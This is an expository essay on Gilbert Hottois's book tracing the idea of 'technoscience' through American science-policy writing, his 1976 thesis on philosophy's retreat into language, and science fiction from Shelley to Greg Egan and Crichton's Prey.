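# Gilbert Hottois's "Généalogies philosophique, politique et imaginaire de la technoscience": where the idea of technoscience came from

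## The book and the political origin of the word "technoscience"

*Généalogies philosophique, politique et imaginaire de la technoscience* is a late book by the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois about the origins of the word "technoscience" and the idea behind it. Hottois uses "genealogy" to mean a history that follows several lines of descent. He follows three: American science policy, his own philosophical work of the 1970s, and science fiction, which is what "imaginaire" refers to in the title. The Paris publisher Vrin published the book in 2013, with a 2014 copyright date.

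Hottois (1946–2019) came from Brussels and taught philosophy at the city's French-speaking Université libre de Bruxelles. He began in the philosophy of language, with a book on Wittgenstein in 1976, then moved to technology and to bioethics, the field for which many readers know him best. He helped found a French society for the philosophy of technology around 1990 and wrote more than twenty-five books, including a science-fiction novel, *Species Technica*, which he wrote in 1981 but published only in 2002.

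"Technoscience" means contemporary research seen as one activity, in which knowing and technical making cannot be separated. In the more familiar picture, scientists find out how the world is, and engineers then apply the findings. In his encyclopedia entry *Technoscience*, Hottois grants that most scientists and philosophers of science still see technology as coming after science and lying outside it. He objects that present-day research is itself "physically manipulative, interventionist, and creative". A laboratory that works out what a gene does in order to make a medicine is learning and acting at the same time. Federico Neresini, in a chapter also called *Technoscience*, argues from grammar that the "and" in "science and technology" presupposes that somebody has first separated the two. Alfred Nordmann's *Primer Science Technoscience* explains that the distinction between basic and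 applied research also disappears as a consequence. This matters for the American part of the story because American science policy depended on that distinction.

Hottois's own example is the Onco mouse, a line of genetically altered mice that researchers have used since the 1980s as a model for studying how certain cancers begin. The mouse is natural because it is a living animal, and artificial because people altered its genes. It serves both theory and practice, and it is patented like an invention even though it is alive. Hottois adds that research on it raises therapeutic, economic, ethical and legal questions together, and that it set the European Union against the United States over whether anyone may patent a living organism. The mouse is a good example because older terms such as "discovery" and "product" each leave out part of what it is, the patent in the first case and the cancer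 research in the second.

The book's proportions are unusual for a history of a concept. The political origin comes first, after an introduction, and is by far the shortest of the genealogies at about ten pages. The philosophical and science-fictional origin takes some thirty more. Nearly a hundred pages are then given to a single text by Hottois, "Philosophie et futur", which has its own editor's introduction and keeps the older hyphenated spelling "techno-science" in its first section heading. About eighty pages on works of science fiction follow, from Mary Shelley to the Australian novelist Greg Egan. The book ends with about twenty pages on whether science fiction sheds any light on the future and a short epilogue that moves "from images to concepts". This account rests on the book's detailed table of contents and on the essays, lectures and reference articles in which Hottois treated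 the same matters.

### Who used the word first

Hottois had a personal stake in where the word came from. In *Technoscience* he writes that it dates from the 1970s and that its "first important occurrence" is in the title of his own 1978 article, "Ethique et techno-science". He describes the article as a protest against philosophers who took science to be theory and discourse and could not see its technical side. In the abstract of a later chapter (Hottois 2018), he still spoke as the word's author, referring to "the period when I first thought it up".

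The French philosopher Xavier Guchet (2011), in *Les technosciences*, agrees and goes slightly further. He calls Hottois the inventor of the term and says that Hottois began to use it regularly in the mid-1970s, some years before the article. Guchet cites no text from those years, so 1978 remains the earliest documented date for Hottois's use of the term.

A rival account credits the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard (1884–1962) with popularising the word's philosophical use in 1953, in *Le matérialisme rationnel*. This account is easy to find but poorly supported. People who repeat it usually cite the whole book, without a page number, and English-language works of the late 1990s. Hottois knew Bachelard's work and instead credits him with the expression "science technique", in connection with *Le nouvel esprit scientifique* (1934). If Bachelard had made "technoscience" current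 in French philosophy in 1953, then Hottois and Guchet, two French-language specialists who discuss him on exactly this point, both missed it, which is possible but unlikely. A single sentence in the 1953 book that uses the word would prove them wrong.

Even if Bachelard used the word first, the origin of Hottois's concept would still need explaining, because their ideas differ. Bachelard saw that instruments help to constitute what science studies, and to that extent he anticipated the concept. But for him, as Guchet explains, an instrument is a theory in material form, so theory keeps its priority. Hottois wanted to give up that priority more completely and to include everything in research that is not theory or symbol, of which instruments are only a part.

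The history of the word "technoscience" is distinct from the history of what it describes. Hottois traces the prehistory of the concept to Francis Bacon, who tied knowledge of causes to the power to intervene. Bensaude Vincent and Loeve (2018), in *Toward a Philosophy of Technosciences*, cite a history by David Channel that finds the roots of technoscience in the chemical industry, electric lighting, and telephone and radio research of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Neither account dates the word itself, and Bensaude Vincent and Loeve write only that the term "gained philosophical significance in the 1970s", so it may have been used earlier outside philosophy.

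Their bibliography contains a hint of one. Among works on nanoparticles and synthetic biology, it lists three articles by the American political scientist Harold Lasswell, from 1946, 1948 and 1957. It also lists a 1960 review of a book on national defence, pieces from 1964 and 1965 on pesticides and on birds of prey, and a 1968 syllabus for the study of science, technology and public policy. These are unexpected in an essay on the philosophy of research objects. An obvious explanation is that the word "technoscience", or something close to it, occurs in them, but the texts would have to be checked to confirm this.

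### The American line

The opening part of the *Généalogies* is titled "Origine politologique de la technoscience". *Politologique* means "belonging to political science", which suggests people who study government more than people who govern. The part has four headings: "technoscience agencies"; "science oriented" and "society-oriented" agencies; technoscience as a political amalgam; and "the technoscience presidency". In three of them Hottois keeps the English in quotation marks, as French authors do with borrowed words. The French *amalgame* can be a neutral word for a blend or a criticism of lumping together things that should be kept apart, and it is unclear from the heading which he meant.

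It is not established who coined the English phrases, or when. The best candidate is W. Henry Lambright, a political scientist at Syracuse University in New York State, two of whose books fit the headings fairly well. *Governing science and technology* (1976) is about the federal agencies that pay for research. *Presidential Management of Science and Technology* (1985) covers Lyndon Johnson's presidency through twenty-four case studies of decisions. The Kirkus Reviews notice of the 1976 book reports a contrast that resembles the one between science-oriented and society-oriented agencies. According to the review, the military and NASA use the machines they commission, and so have more influence than the "less high-powered social agencies" that want better building methods or mass transport.

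The attribution to Lambright is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is circumstantial. The review quotes Lambright's expression "existing technostructures", which shows a liking for compounds with "techno-", but it does not quote "technoscience agencies". The publisher's description of the 1985 book does not contain "technoscience presidency". Someone with both books could confirm or refute the attribution in an hour.

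Whoever coined the phrases, Lambright described the institutions they would name. Lambright (1969) presented *Public Administration and Science and Technology* to the American Political Science Association just after federal research money had stopped growing. A NASA grant had paid for his research. By his figures, the federal government spent about $75 million on research and development in 1940, $2 billion in 1953 and $16 billion in 1966. Agencies were projecting $22 billion for 1970, but spending stayed a little under $17 billion in 1967 and 1968, and officials expected $16.4 billion for 1969. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, growth stopped in about 1968 and did not resume for ten years.

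The Second World War had created this system. In his encyclopedia entry, Hottois names the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, as the original case of the "Big Science" that people usually have in mind when they talk about technoscience politically. By 1969, Lambright reports, the federal government paid for two-thirds of all research and development in the United States. The Defense Department, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission spent roughly three-quarters of the federal money. Only a fifth of the federal total went to the government's own laboratories, while two-thirds went to industry and the rest to universities and non-profit organisations.

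These were "mission-oriented" agencies, each with a practical job such as defending the country, reaching the moon or developing atomic energy. University scientists mostly wanted to do basic research, which Lambright defines as the research an agency directs least. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, had warned in 1945 of a "perverse law" by which applied research drives out pure research whenever people press for quick results. He proposed a separate foundation, governed largely by scientists, to protect pure research. President Truman vetoed the bill that embodied the plan, and Congress did not create the National Science Foundation until 1950. By then the medical, military and atomic agencies had moved into basic research, arguing that they were maintaining a scientific capacity the country could draw on in a future emergency. The Foundation never supplied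 more than about one-eighth of federal support for basic research.

While budgets grew, few people minded that a navy was paying for pure physics. The budget of the National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency, rose from $91 million in 1955 to $930 million in 1963, and Congress regularly gave it more than the president had asked for. When growth stopped, the agencies came to see basic research as a luxury. Johnson declared in 1966 that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time to apply the knowledge. The Defense Department began to withdraw from high-energy and nuclear physics. NASA cut its programme of support for universities from $45 million in 1966 to $9 million in 1969. Lambright concludes that mission agencies are, almost by definition, "fair-weather friends of basic research". Some leading scientists agreed. Donald Hornig, Johnson's departing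 science adviser, proposed a cabinet-level Department of Science with a budget of at least $2 billion, although scientists had fought off a similar plan in 1958.

The paper presents the presidency as the one office that might have made the separate agencies work together, but mostly could not. Lambright's best example is weather modification, a small field with a federal budget of $11.8 million for 1970 and at least seven agencies fighting over it. The president's budget office wanted the agency that contained the Weather Bureau to take the lead. The Bureau of Reclamation, which had three times as much money for the purpose and allies in Congress from dry western states, replied that the other agency "defines coordination as take-over". Lambright asks how a president can hope to carry out a national science policy if he cannot coordinate such a small field. Théo Lefèvre, a former Belgian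 prime minister, had come to a similar conclusion. He reported in 1968 for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that his team had gone to America looking for a science policy and found several.

In one respect, this comes very close to technoscience in Hottois's sense. Lambright treats "research and development" as a single budget item covering science and the technology based on it, and the same agencies fund, house and defend both. An administrator in Washington had practical reasons to think of science and technology as one thing well before philosophers argued that they were. But the quarrel Lambright describes makes sense only if basic and applied research differ, since scientists fear that one will crowd out the other, and agencies cut one to save the other. Lambright's "technoscience agency" could just be shorthand for "science and technology agency", implying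 nothing about whether knowing and making are separable in the laboratory.

For that reason an earlier American use would damage Hottois's claim less than it might seem to, and how much would depend on the date. If "technoscience agencies" does appear in the 1976 book, it precedes the 1978 article by two years. Guchet's word "inventor" would then be doubtful, at least in print, but Hottois's more guarded "first important occurrence" could still hold for philosophy. A use that began only in 1985 would be a parallel and would not weaken his claim. If Lasswell used the word in the 1940s, Hottois's statement that nobody coined it until the 1970s is false. Hottois may still have arrived at it independently, since anyone with a reason to join "techno-" to "science" can do so. He evidently saw some of this himself. The contents page of the *Généalogies* lists a political-science origin for technoscience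 before his own philosophical one.

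## The philosophical origin: science as action, not language

Hottois first set out the philosophical argument in his doctoral thesis, which he defended in Brussels in 1976. Its title translates as "Essay on the causes, forms and limits of the inflation of language in contemporary philosophy", and the university's press published a shortened version in 1979. Missa (2022), in *Éloge de Gilbert Hottois*, quotes a sentence from the thesis's early pages that contains both "techno-science" and "transhuman". The thesis therefore used the term two years before Hottois's 1978 article, and in the same year as Lambright's book on the federal agencies. Jean-Noël Missa, who was Hottois's student and later his colleague and friend, writes as an admirer, but he also had access to Hottois's unpublished notes.

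A 1972 article shows Hottois reacting against the left-wing theory that dominated discussion at the university after the student revolt of May 1968. Commenting on a book by one of his teachers, Pierre Verstraeten, he objected that Marxist strategy assumes a natural human body and leaves out the possibility that people might physically transform it, along with its needs. He wrote that the concept most in need of revision was technique. Missa (2021), in *Gilbert Hottois y "Species Technica"*, quotes the passage in Spanish, with the phrase "technoscientific practice". If the French original has the same adjective, Hottois was using a form of the word "technoscience" by 1972.

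According to the thesis, twentieth-century philosophers treated science as a matter of language and theory, but actual research acts physically on things and changes them. A philosophy that deals only in language therefore misses what science has become.

### Philosophy shut up in language

Hottois attacked the view that science is above all a matter of language, symbols and theory, which he called "logotheoretical". In a passage of 2004 that Guchet quotes, he finds this view everywhere from the Vienna Circle through Popper to Kuhn and Feyerabend. The Vienna Circle wanted to restate science in a logically exact language, while Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if observation could refute it. Thomas Kuhn described long periods of agreement broken by revolutions, and Paul Feyerabend denied that science has a single method. Hottois objected that, despite these differences, they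 all took theories to be the main thing about science. His explanation, according to the publisher's summary of Hottois (2004), *Philosophy of Science, Philosophy of Technology*, is that the philosophy of science grew out of the philosophy of language and took over its model. Philosophers of technology mostly ignored the philosophy of science.

He made the same charge against the main schools of continental Europe: phenomenology, which describes how things appear in experience; hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation; and structuralism, which analyses culture as a system of signs. He called what they share with English-speaking philosophy "secondarity", meaning talk about talk. Goffi (1988), in *Gilbert Hottois, penseur de la technique*, illustrates a milder kind with a metal bar. A physicist says that heat makes the bar expand, and the philosopher asks what the physicist means by "cause".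 The philosopher is still discussing the bar, but only through what the physicist says about it. In the more serious kind, which Hottois associated with Heidegger, Gadamer, Merleau-Ponty and Derrida, philosophers comment on other commentary until nobody is discussing anything outside language. They then come to assert that being is language, or that everything is dialogue, and this is the "inflation" of the title.

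Hottois did not object to language itself. Hottois (1986), *L'inflation du langage et la dissociation du sens dans la philosophie contemporaine*, a lecture to Quebec philosophers, describes healthy language as a balance between reference, which picks things out, and "signifiance", the perspective that words add. A language of pure reference would have one name per thing, so nobody could call Venus both the morning star and the shepherd's star, while a language of pure signifiance would be about nothing. He thought logic and science tempted some philosophers towards pure reference, and poetry and literature tempted others towards pure signifiance.

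The diagnosis is sweeping and fits the 1970s better than later decades. Guchet points out that since the 1980s many scholars have studied the material side of laboratory work, as Hottois had asked. Damar Singh (1997), reviewing *Entre symboles & technosciences*, a collection of Hottois's articles, adds that a philosophy concerned with forms of language still has some content.

### What researchers do

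Hottois set the "operative" against this picture, meaning what physically acts on things and changes them, as opposed to describing or interpreting them. In his account, ancient science consisted of looking and defining, guided by the question "what is it?". Modern science displaced it through experiment and mathematics, and Hottois counts both as operative. Experiment clearly qualifies, since it puts apparatus between the researcher and nature. Mathematics looks like a language, but he counts it as operative because people calculate by manipulating signs according to rules, without considering what the signs mean. He cites Leibniz, who called this kind of thinking "blind". Hottois wrote "techno-science" to mark how far both operations had entered science.

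He then argues that technique differs in kind from anything symbolic, meaning anything that belongs to language, meaning or culture. People can name a forest, paint it or hold it sacred without changing the trees, but felling it changes it physically. The contrast is sharpest when the object is a human being. A psychoanalyst treats a patient entirely through speech, while a doctor who stimulates an area of the brain or alters its chemistry can change the patient's mood or memory without relying on meaning. Goffi adds the example of phencyclidine, a synthetic drug that vets have used as an anaesthetic. In people it can produce a state that clinicians cannot tell from acute schizophrenia, and doctors hoped to learn from it how the illness works chemically.

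These cases show that an intervention can succeed without the patient understanding it, but not that researchers can do without theory. Nobody would look for a drug's effect on a neurotransmitter without some idea of what neurotransmitters do. Hottois needs the second, stronger claim, so his disagreement with Bachelard matters more than it might seem.

Bachelard came close to Hottois's view. In *Technoscience*, Hottois credits him with placing the new scientific spirit under the dominant influence of mathematical and technical operations, the two that Hottois also singles out. But Bachelard kept theory first, even in his account of instruments. On his view, a thermometer is a piece of physics about heat and expansion built in glass, and to understand it we have to go back to the physics. Hottois thinks this doesn't go far enough, because it lets philosophers keep studying theories and assume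 that the apparatus needs no attention of its own.

Hottois also offered a hypothesis about why philosophers had retreated into language. Science had taken over the task of saying what exists, and technology was going further, threatening to alter the "living being that has speech", as Greek philosophers defined the human. Philosophers could not put this into their own terms, so they shut it out and wrote about language instead. Hottois called this "foreclosure", a term from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, and described philosophy as schizophrenic, at least as a metaphor. The explanation is thin for so many different philosophers, and he offers little evidence that fear of technology drove any one of them. His main conclusion does not depend on this hypothesis, because a philosopher who ignores laboratories will misdescribe science whatever the motive. He did not mean the argument as an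 attack on technology, and he ended the lecture by calling it an invitation to philosophers to attend to the environment in which they "live, think and die".

### "Philosophie et futur"

Missa identifies the long text at the centre of the *Généalogies* as the third and last part of this same 1976 thesis, and says that Hottois himself wrote the "editor's" note that introduces it. In the note, Hottois refers to himself by his surname, as though presenting somebody else's document. This suits a genealogy, which uses the old text as evidence. Missa gives the thesis part the title "Le mur cosmique" ("The cosmic wall"), but in the 2013 book that title heads only one of eight divisions, so Hottois may have renamed the part when he prepared the 1979 version.

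The fullest account of that version is Robert's (1982) review, *L'inflation du langage selon Gilbert Hottois*, which quotes it at length. Hottois warned that these pages might revolt his readers, and said they were the pages he cared about most. He wanted a "deflation" of language, in which philosophers would stop treating speech as the essence of the human and the only bridge to the rest of the universe. His central hypothesis was that neither mathematics nor technique is linguistic in nature. He admitted that he supported it more with testimony than with reasons, and that many arguments could count against it.

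The cosmic wall is the point at which language fails. People can describe what they know, but the future is opaque because what researchers will one day be able to do depends on discoveries that nobody has made. Missa explains that even the inventions that will follow directly from present research are hard to foresee. Later techniques will rest on layers of knowledge that do not yet exist, so no one can describe their effects at all.

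Hottois's response was "cosmic prospection", which he distinguished from futurology, the attempt to predict what will happen. Prospection means trying out whatever is possible, because theory cannot replace the trial. His example was genetics, where researchers already had to alter living things to make progress in basic biology. He acknowledged that prospection carries "absolute risks", because nobody can survey the ground before acting, as a prudent person would. He still preferred prudence to a general refusal, and he attributed such refusal to an archaic imagination.

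Hottois's "new imaginary" was the stock of images that people were drawing from science fiction, futurology and technological utopias, and he thought philosophers should take it seriously. If concepts fail at the wall, images might at least keep people aware that there is something beyond it. He hoped that it could "perhaps" act as a counterweight, apparently to the human wish to stay human. Human dignity might then lie in the "audacity and the risk" of negating human nature, whereas earlier thinkers had placed it in accepting that nature and its limits. Hottois ends the thesis by adding that there is no exaltation in saying so.

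Robert admired the project's boldness but thought it could not be carried out. He objected that Hottois has to use language to talk about the operative, and that it is too easy to declare that mathematics is not a language. The first objection is limited, because a surgeon needs words to describe an operation, but that does not make the operation verbal. Still, philosophers cannot get outside language in the way Hottois sometimes seems to want. The second objection is more serious, because his whole case for calling theoretical science operative depends on mathematics. Jean Ladrière, the philosopher who wrote the preface to the 1979 book, had already asked whether the idea of humans understanding themselves without any *logos* (speech or reason) has any real content.

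### The million-year question

Hottois's best-known way of making the future vivid was to ask what will become of the human being in a million years. In the 1979 text he argues that we are very unlikely to survive that long in our present form. He asks the reader to imagine a hundred million years of wars, revolutions and steadily rising purchasing power, or "a tradition ten million years old". These examples are deliberately absurd, because history as people usually tell it assumes that the same kind of creature is there at the end.

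The symbolic approach to the question is to say what a human being is or ought to be, through definitions, images, interpretations and values. In *Technoscience*, Hottois objects that humans are also open to "techno-physical invention", meaning experiments, mutations, prostheses and cyborgs. A definition of the human does not determine what bodies will exist after a million years of such changes, and it may not even remain intelligible. In a 1984 book on ethics, Hottois argued that humans can be the measure of techno-science only if techno-science does not alter them, and it does. Goffi gives the example of biochemists stopping ageing for good. Most philosophy from Plato's *Phaedo* to Heidegger's *Being and Time* would then become impenetrable to the people concerned, because they would no longer share the experience of mortality that it discusses.

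This shows only that symbols are not enough. They still count, because people use words and values to decide which experiments to run. Damar Singh makes a related point, that realising any technical dream depends on consensus and a common will.

In 1978, Hottois attached a practical question to the word "technoscience": "What are we to make of human beings?" Missa treats the million-year question as essentially theoretical and this one as urgent, because it requires decisions now. It is also awkward for ethics, since ethical categories belong to the human form of life. Anyone who uses them to judge whether that form should continue relies on a standard that might disappear with it.

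The thesis uses the words "transhuman", "posthuman" and "abhuman" for what might come instead. The Latin prefixes suggest differences, since *trans* means across or beyond, *post* after, and *ab* away from. "Abhuman" suits the argument best because it implies neither improvement nor a destination. But Hottois does not seem to have distinguished the three strictly. According to Missa, all of them evoked for him how transitory the species is on a cosmic scale. Much later, the title of Hottois (2015), *Visages du trans/posthumanisme à la lumière de la question de l'humanisme*, still joined two of them with a slash. There he provisionally defined transhumanism as encouraging the voluntary and indefinite enhancement of individuals' capacities by material technologies. People can support or oppose such a programme, whereas the three adjectives in the thesis describe a possible fate. He may have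 distinguished the terms more firmly in a short passage of the *Généalogies* headed "Abhumain, transhumain, posthumain".

### "Le signe et la technique" and Goffi's objections

In 1984 Hottois condensed the thesis into *Le signe et la technique* ("The sign and technique"), the book that made his name abroad. Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technological society, wrote the preface. The book mainly argues against the idea that technology is an instrument through which people will realise their own nature. In Goffi's reconstruction, Hottois replies that technology alters the nature it was supposed to fulfil, and that it develops without a goal, as mutations occur in biology. He adds that whatever is possible will sooner or later be done. Nobody at the end of the Pliocene, some two and a half million years ago, could have predicted how the upright walkers of the steppe would evolve, and we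 are no better able to predict where technology will lead.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that everything possible will be done. The American agencies of the 1960s dropped whole lines of research when their budgets stopped growing, which suggests that people choose among possibilities. Hottois could answer that a ten-year cut is negligible over a million years, but that would make the claim almost impossible to test.

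The cosmic wall returns in this book as "black transcendence", the "blind and mute" engendering of the future. Hottois recognised its fascination but rejected it. According to Goffi, he recommended resisting it without illusions to preserve the possibility of ethical feeling, which requires authentically human life to continue on Earth. In the extreme case, the choice is between power, which realises every possibility and eliminates the human, and a prudence guided by love, which gives up some possibilities to keep the human. This clearly departs from the end of the thesis, where dignity lay in risking human nature. Missa gives this change less weight and stresses the continuity of Hottois's transhumanism from the thesis to his last books.

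Goffi thought highly of the book, but he objected to the argument on which the word "techno-science" depends. Hottois had argued that not even pure research is theoretical, because its purity is mathematical and mathematics is only the manipulation of signs. Goffi recognised this as instrumentalism, the view that a physical theory is a device for predicting results and does not describe or explain anything. He replied that a theory can explain without predicting, or predict without explaining, and gave Darwin's theory of evolution as the standard example of the two being separate. He added that realism, the view held by Popper and Mario Bunge that physical theories refer to real things, remained a serious rival to instrumentalism. He also argued that nobody could popularise theories if they were bare formalism, and people do popularise them. Goffi concluded that if science differs from technique,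 even if only in principle, one cannot strictly speak of techno-science.

Hottois does not appear to have answered Goffi in print. The disagreement did no lasting harm, since Goffi wrote the preface to Hottois's 2017 book on transhumanism (reviewed in La Vie des idées, 2018). Of the three objections, the one from Darwin is the most damaging, because Hottois's favourite cases come from biology, where much of the theory is not mathematical. Hottois's later encyclopedia entry makes a much weaker claim, defining technoscience by the "strong interactions" between science and technology. Its example of gene research still holds if the resulting theory is a true description of the gene.

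## Science fiction as source and test of the idea

Isaac Asimov, the American science-fiction writer, described three stories that an author in 1880 might have written about the motor car. In the first, an inventor overcomes every technical failure, and the author then praises the machine's power and speed. In the second, competitors or machine-breakers try to steal or sabotage the invention. The third is set in a society where cars are ordinary, with an oil industry, fast roads across the countryside, sprawling cities, accidents and congestion. A writer in 1880 could easily have imagined the car and some of what it could do, but would have found it very hard to foresee traffic jams.

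In *De l'intérêt de la sf pour les débats autour des technosciences*, Hottois uses this example to explain why philosophers should read science fiction. The text was a lecture for HiPhiS's 2010 debate on nanotechnology in Montpellier, the *Conférence-controverse sur les NANOS*, where Bernadette Bensaude Vincent also spoke. He treats such stories as thought experiments, in which the author explores what would follow from an imagined case rather than predicting the future. He thinks it is important to have many different experiments on the same novelty, because people tend to judge a new thing from their own limited stock of images.

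The example is a little too convenient, because Asimov already knew about traffic jams when he made it up. An author writing the third story in 1880 might have filled it with consequences that never came. The example shows what kind of question fiction can raise, but it isn't evidence that fiction has often raised the right one in time.

Philosophers have long invented short scenarios of their own, from Achilles and the tortoise to Hilary Putnam's brains in vats and Derek Parfit's teleporter. Hottois thinks they usually open up possibilities in order to discard them and keep only what is necessary or essential. By contrast, one of science fiction's working assumptions is that every limit is contingent, meaning that it may be real but could have been otherwise.

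Hottois also had a practical reason for his interest in science fiction. Since the late 1990s the European Union has required an ethical assessment of the research projects it funds. Assessors look at the research process, its stated aim, and possible later uses that the project does not intend. Assessing those later uses requires imagining a future. Hottois complains that bioethical debates are full of such imagined futures, that the people who offer them seldom admit they are imagining them, and that the scenarios are often one-sided and poorly worked out.

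### What the young Hottois read

In the *Généalogies* Hottois contrasts an outdated image of science passed on by philosophy with a forward-looking one inspired by science fiction. His own biography supports this account. Missa quotes unpublished notes in which Hottois says he "fell" into science fiction at ten or twelve, mostly through cheap French paperbacks. He did not think the stories were true, but he assumed that people would later be able to do such things. He wrote two or three stories himself, including one in which human beings are a kind of robot invented by extraterrestrials. He largely gave up this reading when he began to study philosophy, but by then, he wrote, it had had ample time to shape the imagination he drew on to criticise the philosophers.

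Missa names four works as the main influences on the thesis. One is a novel, *His Master's Voice* by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. The other three are essays or popular science: Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, *Report on Planet Three* by the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, and *The Cosmic Connection* by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Missa explains that Hottois cited only what seemed academically respectable, so the paperbacks may have mattered more than the references show. Still, the documented source of the idea is speculative writing about science more broadly, including fiction.

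Missa also reports that Hottois's knowledge of science at the time came essentially from science fiction, futurology and popular science. This is awkward, because Hottois accused his colleagues of ignoring what researchers do. He could take from fiction the question of what research might make of human beings, but he could not learn from it how far research depends on theory. Goffi later pressed him on this point.

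Hottois's own novel, *Species Technica*, gives better evidence that the images came before the concepts. He wrote it in about two weeks over Easter 1981. Its hero, André Gillian, is a philosopher of technology who has written a book of the same name. Three years later Hottois published *Le signe et la technique*, whose main words have the same initials, and he afterwards said that it put into concepts what the novel had expressed through metaphor and narrative. But the thesis was already five years old when he wrote the novel, so the fiction and the philosophy influenced each other.

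### Shelley, Renard and Gernsback

The Montpellier lecture traces science fiction to three origins, each with its own attitude to science. The English attitude is fear. The British critic and novelist Brian Aldiss dated the genre from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), and Hottois follows him in deriving it from the Gothic novel, which frightened readers with ghosts and other supernatural beings. Shelley wanted a similar effect without the supernatural, so she drew on the dreams and nightmares that the natural sciences had begun to inspire. Her Frankenstein succeeds after turning from alchemy to scientific methods.

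American science fiction began with enthusiasm for science and technology. Hugo Gernsback sold radio sets from 1905 and, from 1908, published technical magazines for hobbyists that included stories. In April 1926 he launched *Amazing Stories* as a magazine of "scientifiction". The term "science fiction" followed in June 1929, in his editorial for the first issue of *Science Wonder Stories*. Gernsback told his readers that they belonged to the people who move civilisation forward, and he thought it "most unwise in this age to declare anything impossible". Hottois compares this attitude to faith, and calls most of what Gernsback printed "technique fiction" because the stories were about devices.

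The English poet William Wilson had already used "science-fiction" in a book of 1851, but Hottois regards this as an isolated occurrence and still treats Gernsback as the founder. He evidently thinks a word begins when people start to organise something around it, here a magazine or a readership. By the same standard, a stray earlier use of "technoscience" would not undermine his own claim to the word.

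The French novelist Maurice Renard stands between these two writers. In a 1909 essay on what he called the "scientific-marvellous" novel, he found Jules Verne timid for describing machines that were about to exist, such as the submarine, while H. G. Wells dared to launch science "into the unknown" with a time machine. Renard also distrusted the popular idea of progress as more comfort and power. He wrote of "improving prostheses" that would strengthen our muscles and senses, but he thought the aeroplane was a greater advance. He observed that we can use our arms as fins but not as wings, so flight takes people into the element of another species and changes their form of life. Renard is the closest of the three writers to Hottois, who also cared more about whether technology leads away from the human altogether than about what it adds to human powers.

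John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* from 1937 and published much of Asimov's early work, is the other "promoter" of the genre in the *Généalogies*. Hottois devotes about ten pages to him and five to Gernsback. He associates Gernsback with technoscience at the origin of science fiction, and Campbell with a period when technoscience and science fiction were both evolving. In the lecture, Hottois mentions Campbell only in passing, placing him with Gernsback in the age of American technical fiction.

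Science fiction can be both a product and a source of technoscience without circularity, because it grew out of the research itself and later contributed to the concept. Radio, electricity and aviation inspired the stories that Gernsback's readers read in the 1920s, and such stories helped Hottois form a concept of that kind of research fifty years later.

Hottois did not want to settle on a single starting point for science fiction. His posthumous book, *La science-fiction. Une introduction historique et philosophique* (2022), has one section on the view that the genre begins with Gernsback and another on the view that it begins with Shelley, and it goes back as far as Lucian, who described imaginary journeys into space in the second century. In Montpellier he traced the theme of life on other worlds further back, to the Greek atomists. They supposed that atoms combine in an infinite void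 to form many worlds, some of them inhabited, so for Hottois the genre's oldest themes come from materialism. Platonic, Aristotelian and then Christian thought pushed the idea of many worlds aside for well over a thousand years, and the Inquisition burned Giordano Bruno in 1600 after he refused to renounce it.

### The novels, from advertising to the theory of everything

The *Généalogies* examines four novels and one series from the second half of the twentieth century. In *The Space Merchants* (1953), by Frederik Pohl and Cyril Kornbluth, advertising agencies dominate an overcrowded Earth, research serves sales, and a copywriter has to persuade people to settle on Venus. The novel is close to Asimov's third kind of story, because the inventions are already in place and the plot centers on who profits from them.

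In *Timescape* (1980), a novel by the physicist Gregory Benford, scientists in a dying world of 1998 try to warn the early 1960s by sending a message back in time. A young researcher in California receives it as noise in his experiment. Hottois discusses the book under two aspects, "speculative vertigo" and technoscience in society. The novel raises paradoxes about changing the past, which fit the first aspect, and its physicists spend much of their time worrying about grants, rivals and careers, which fits the second.

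With Bruce Sterling's *Schismatrix* (1985), the subject becomes the human body. People have spread through the solar system and split into factions, including the Shapers, who alter themselves through genetics, and the Mechanists, who use prostheses and software. Hottois takes up the novel's politics, its "technocultures", its posthumans, and the humans who remain on Earth. The factions use different technologies to become different kinds of creature, and they go to war over it. This matters for his larger argument because it means that technology in the novel has no single natural outcome that we could choose to accept or reject. Hottois (2017) returned to novels about cyborgs and enhanced humans in *Transhumanism in Science-Fiction* and used them to ask what a person is.

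The Culture, the setting of a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, is a galactic society without money or scarcity, where artificial minds far more intelligent than people do most of the governing. Hottois calls it a "very technophile" civilisation and finds a "technoscientific materialism" in it. He also discusses its forms of transcendence, including how its citizens end their lives or avoid ending them. In *Excession* (1996), even the artificial minds meet an object they cannot understand, so a society with great technical power still cannot foresee everything.

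Hottois gives the most space to Greg Egan's *Distress* (1995), about twenty-five pages, more than the first three novels together. In the novel, a journalist covers a physics conference where a scientist is to present a theory of everything. The conference takes place on an artificial island that anarchists have grown with pirated biotechnology. Hottois describes the novel's politics as a postmodern, libertarian utopia favourable to technoscience. He also takes from it several cases that bear on the definition of the human. These include people who have removed all signs of sex from their bodies, and the "Voluntary Autists", partly autistic people who demand the right to surgery that would make them fully autistic. One of the Autists objects to people using the word "humanity" to discredit those who are different.

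One difficulty for a materialist reading of *Distress* is that some characters believe whoever completes the theory of everything will thereby bring the universe into being, and the ending partly supports them. A theory that makes the world seems to be just what Hottois had accused philosophers of believing in. He can avoid this objection only if mathematics is itself an operation, as he had maintained since his thesis, and he does discuss "mathematical operativity" in connection with the novel. His most ambitious example therefore depends on this view of mathematics, the part of his philosophy that his critics found least convincing.

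### Three stories about very small machines

In Montpellier, Hottois identified a modern successor to each of the three traditions, choosing stories that bear on nanotechnology. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002) continues Shelley's tradition. In the novel, a company working secretly for the American military builds swarms of tiny machines, partly from bacteria, and programs them to hunt. The swarms escape into the desert, learn, reproduce and finally take over human bodies. Hottois points out that Crichton describes the swarms as if they were ghosts and vampires, even though everything in the plot has a material explanation.

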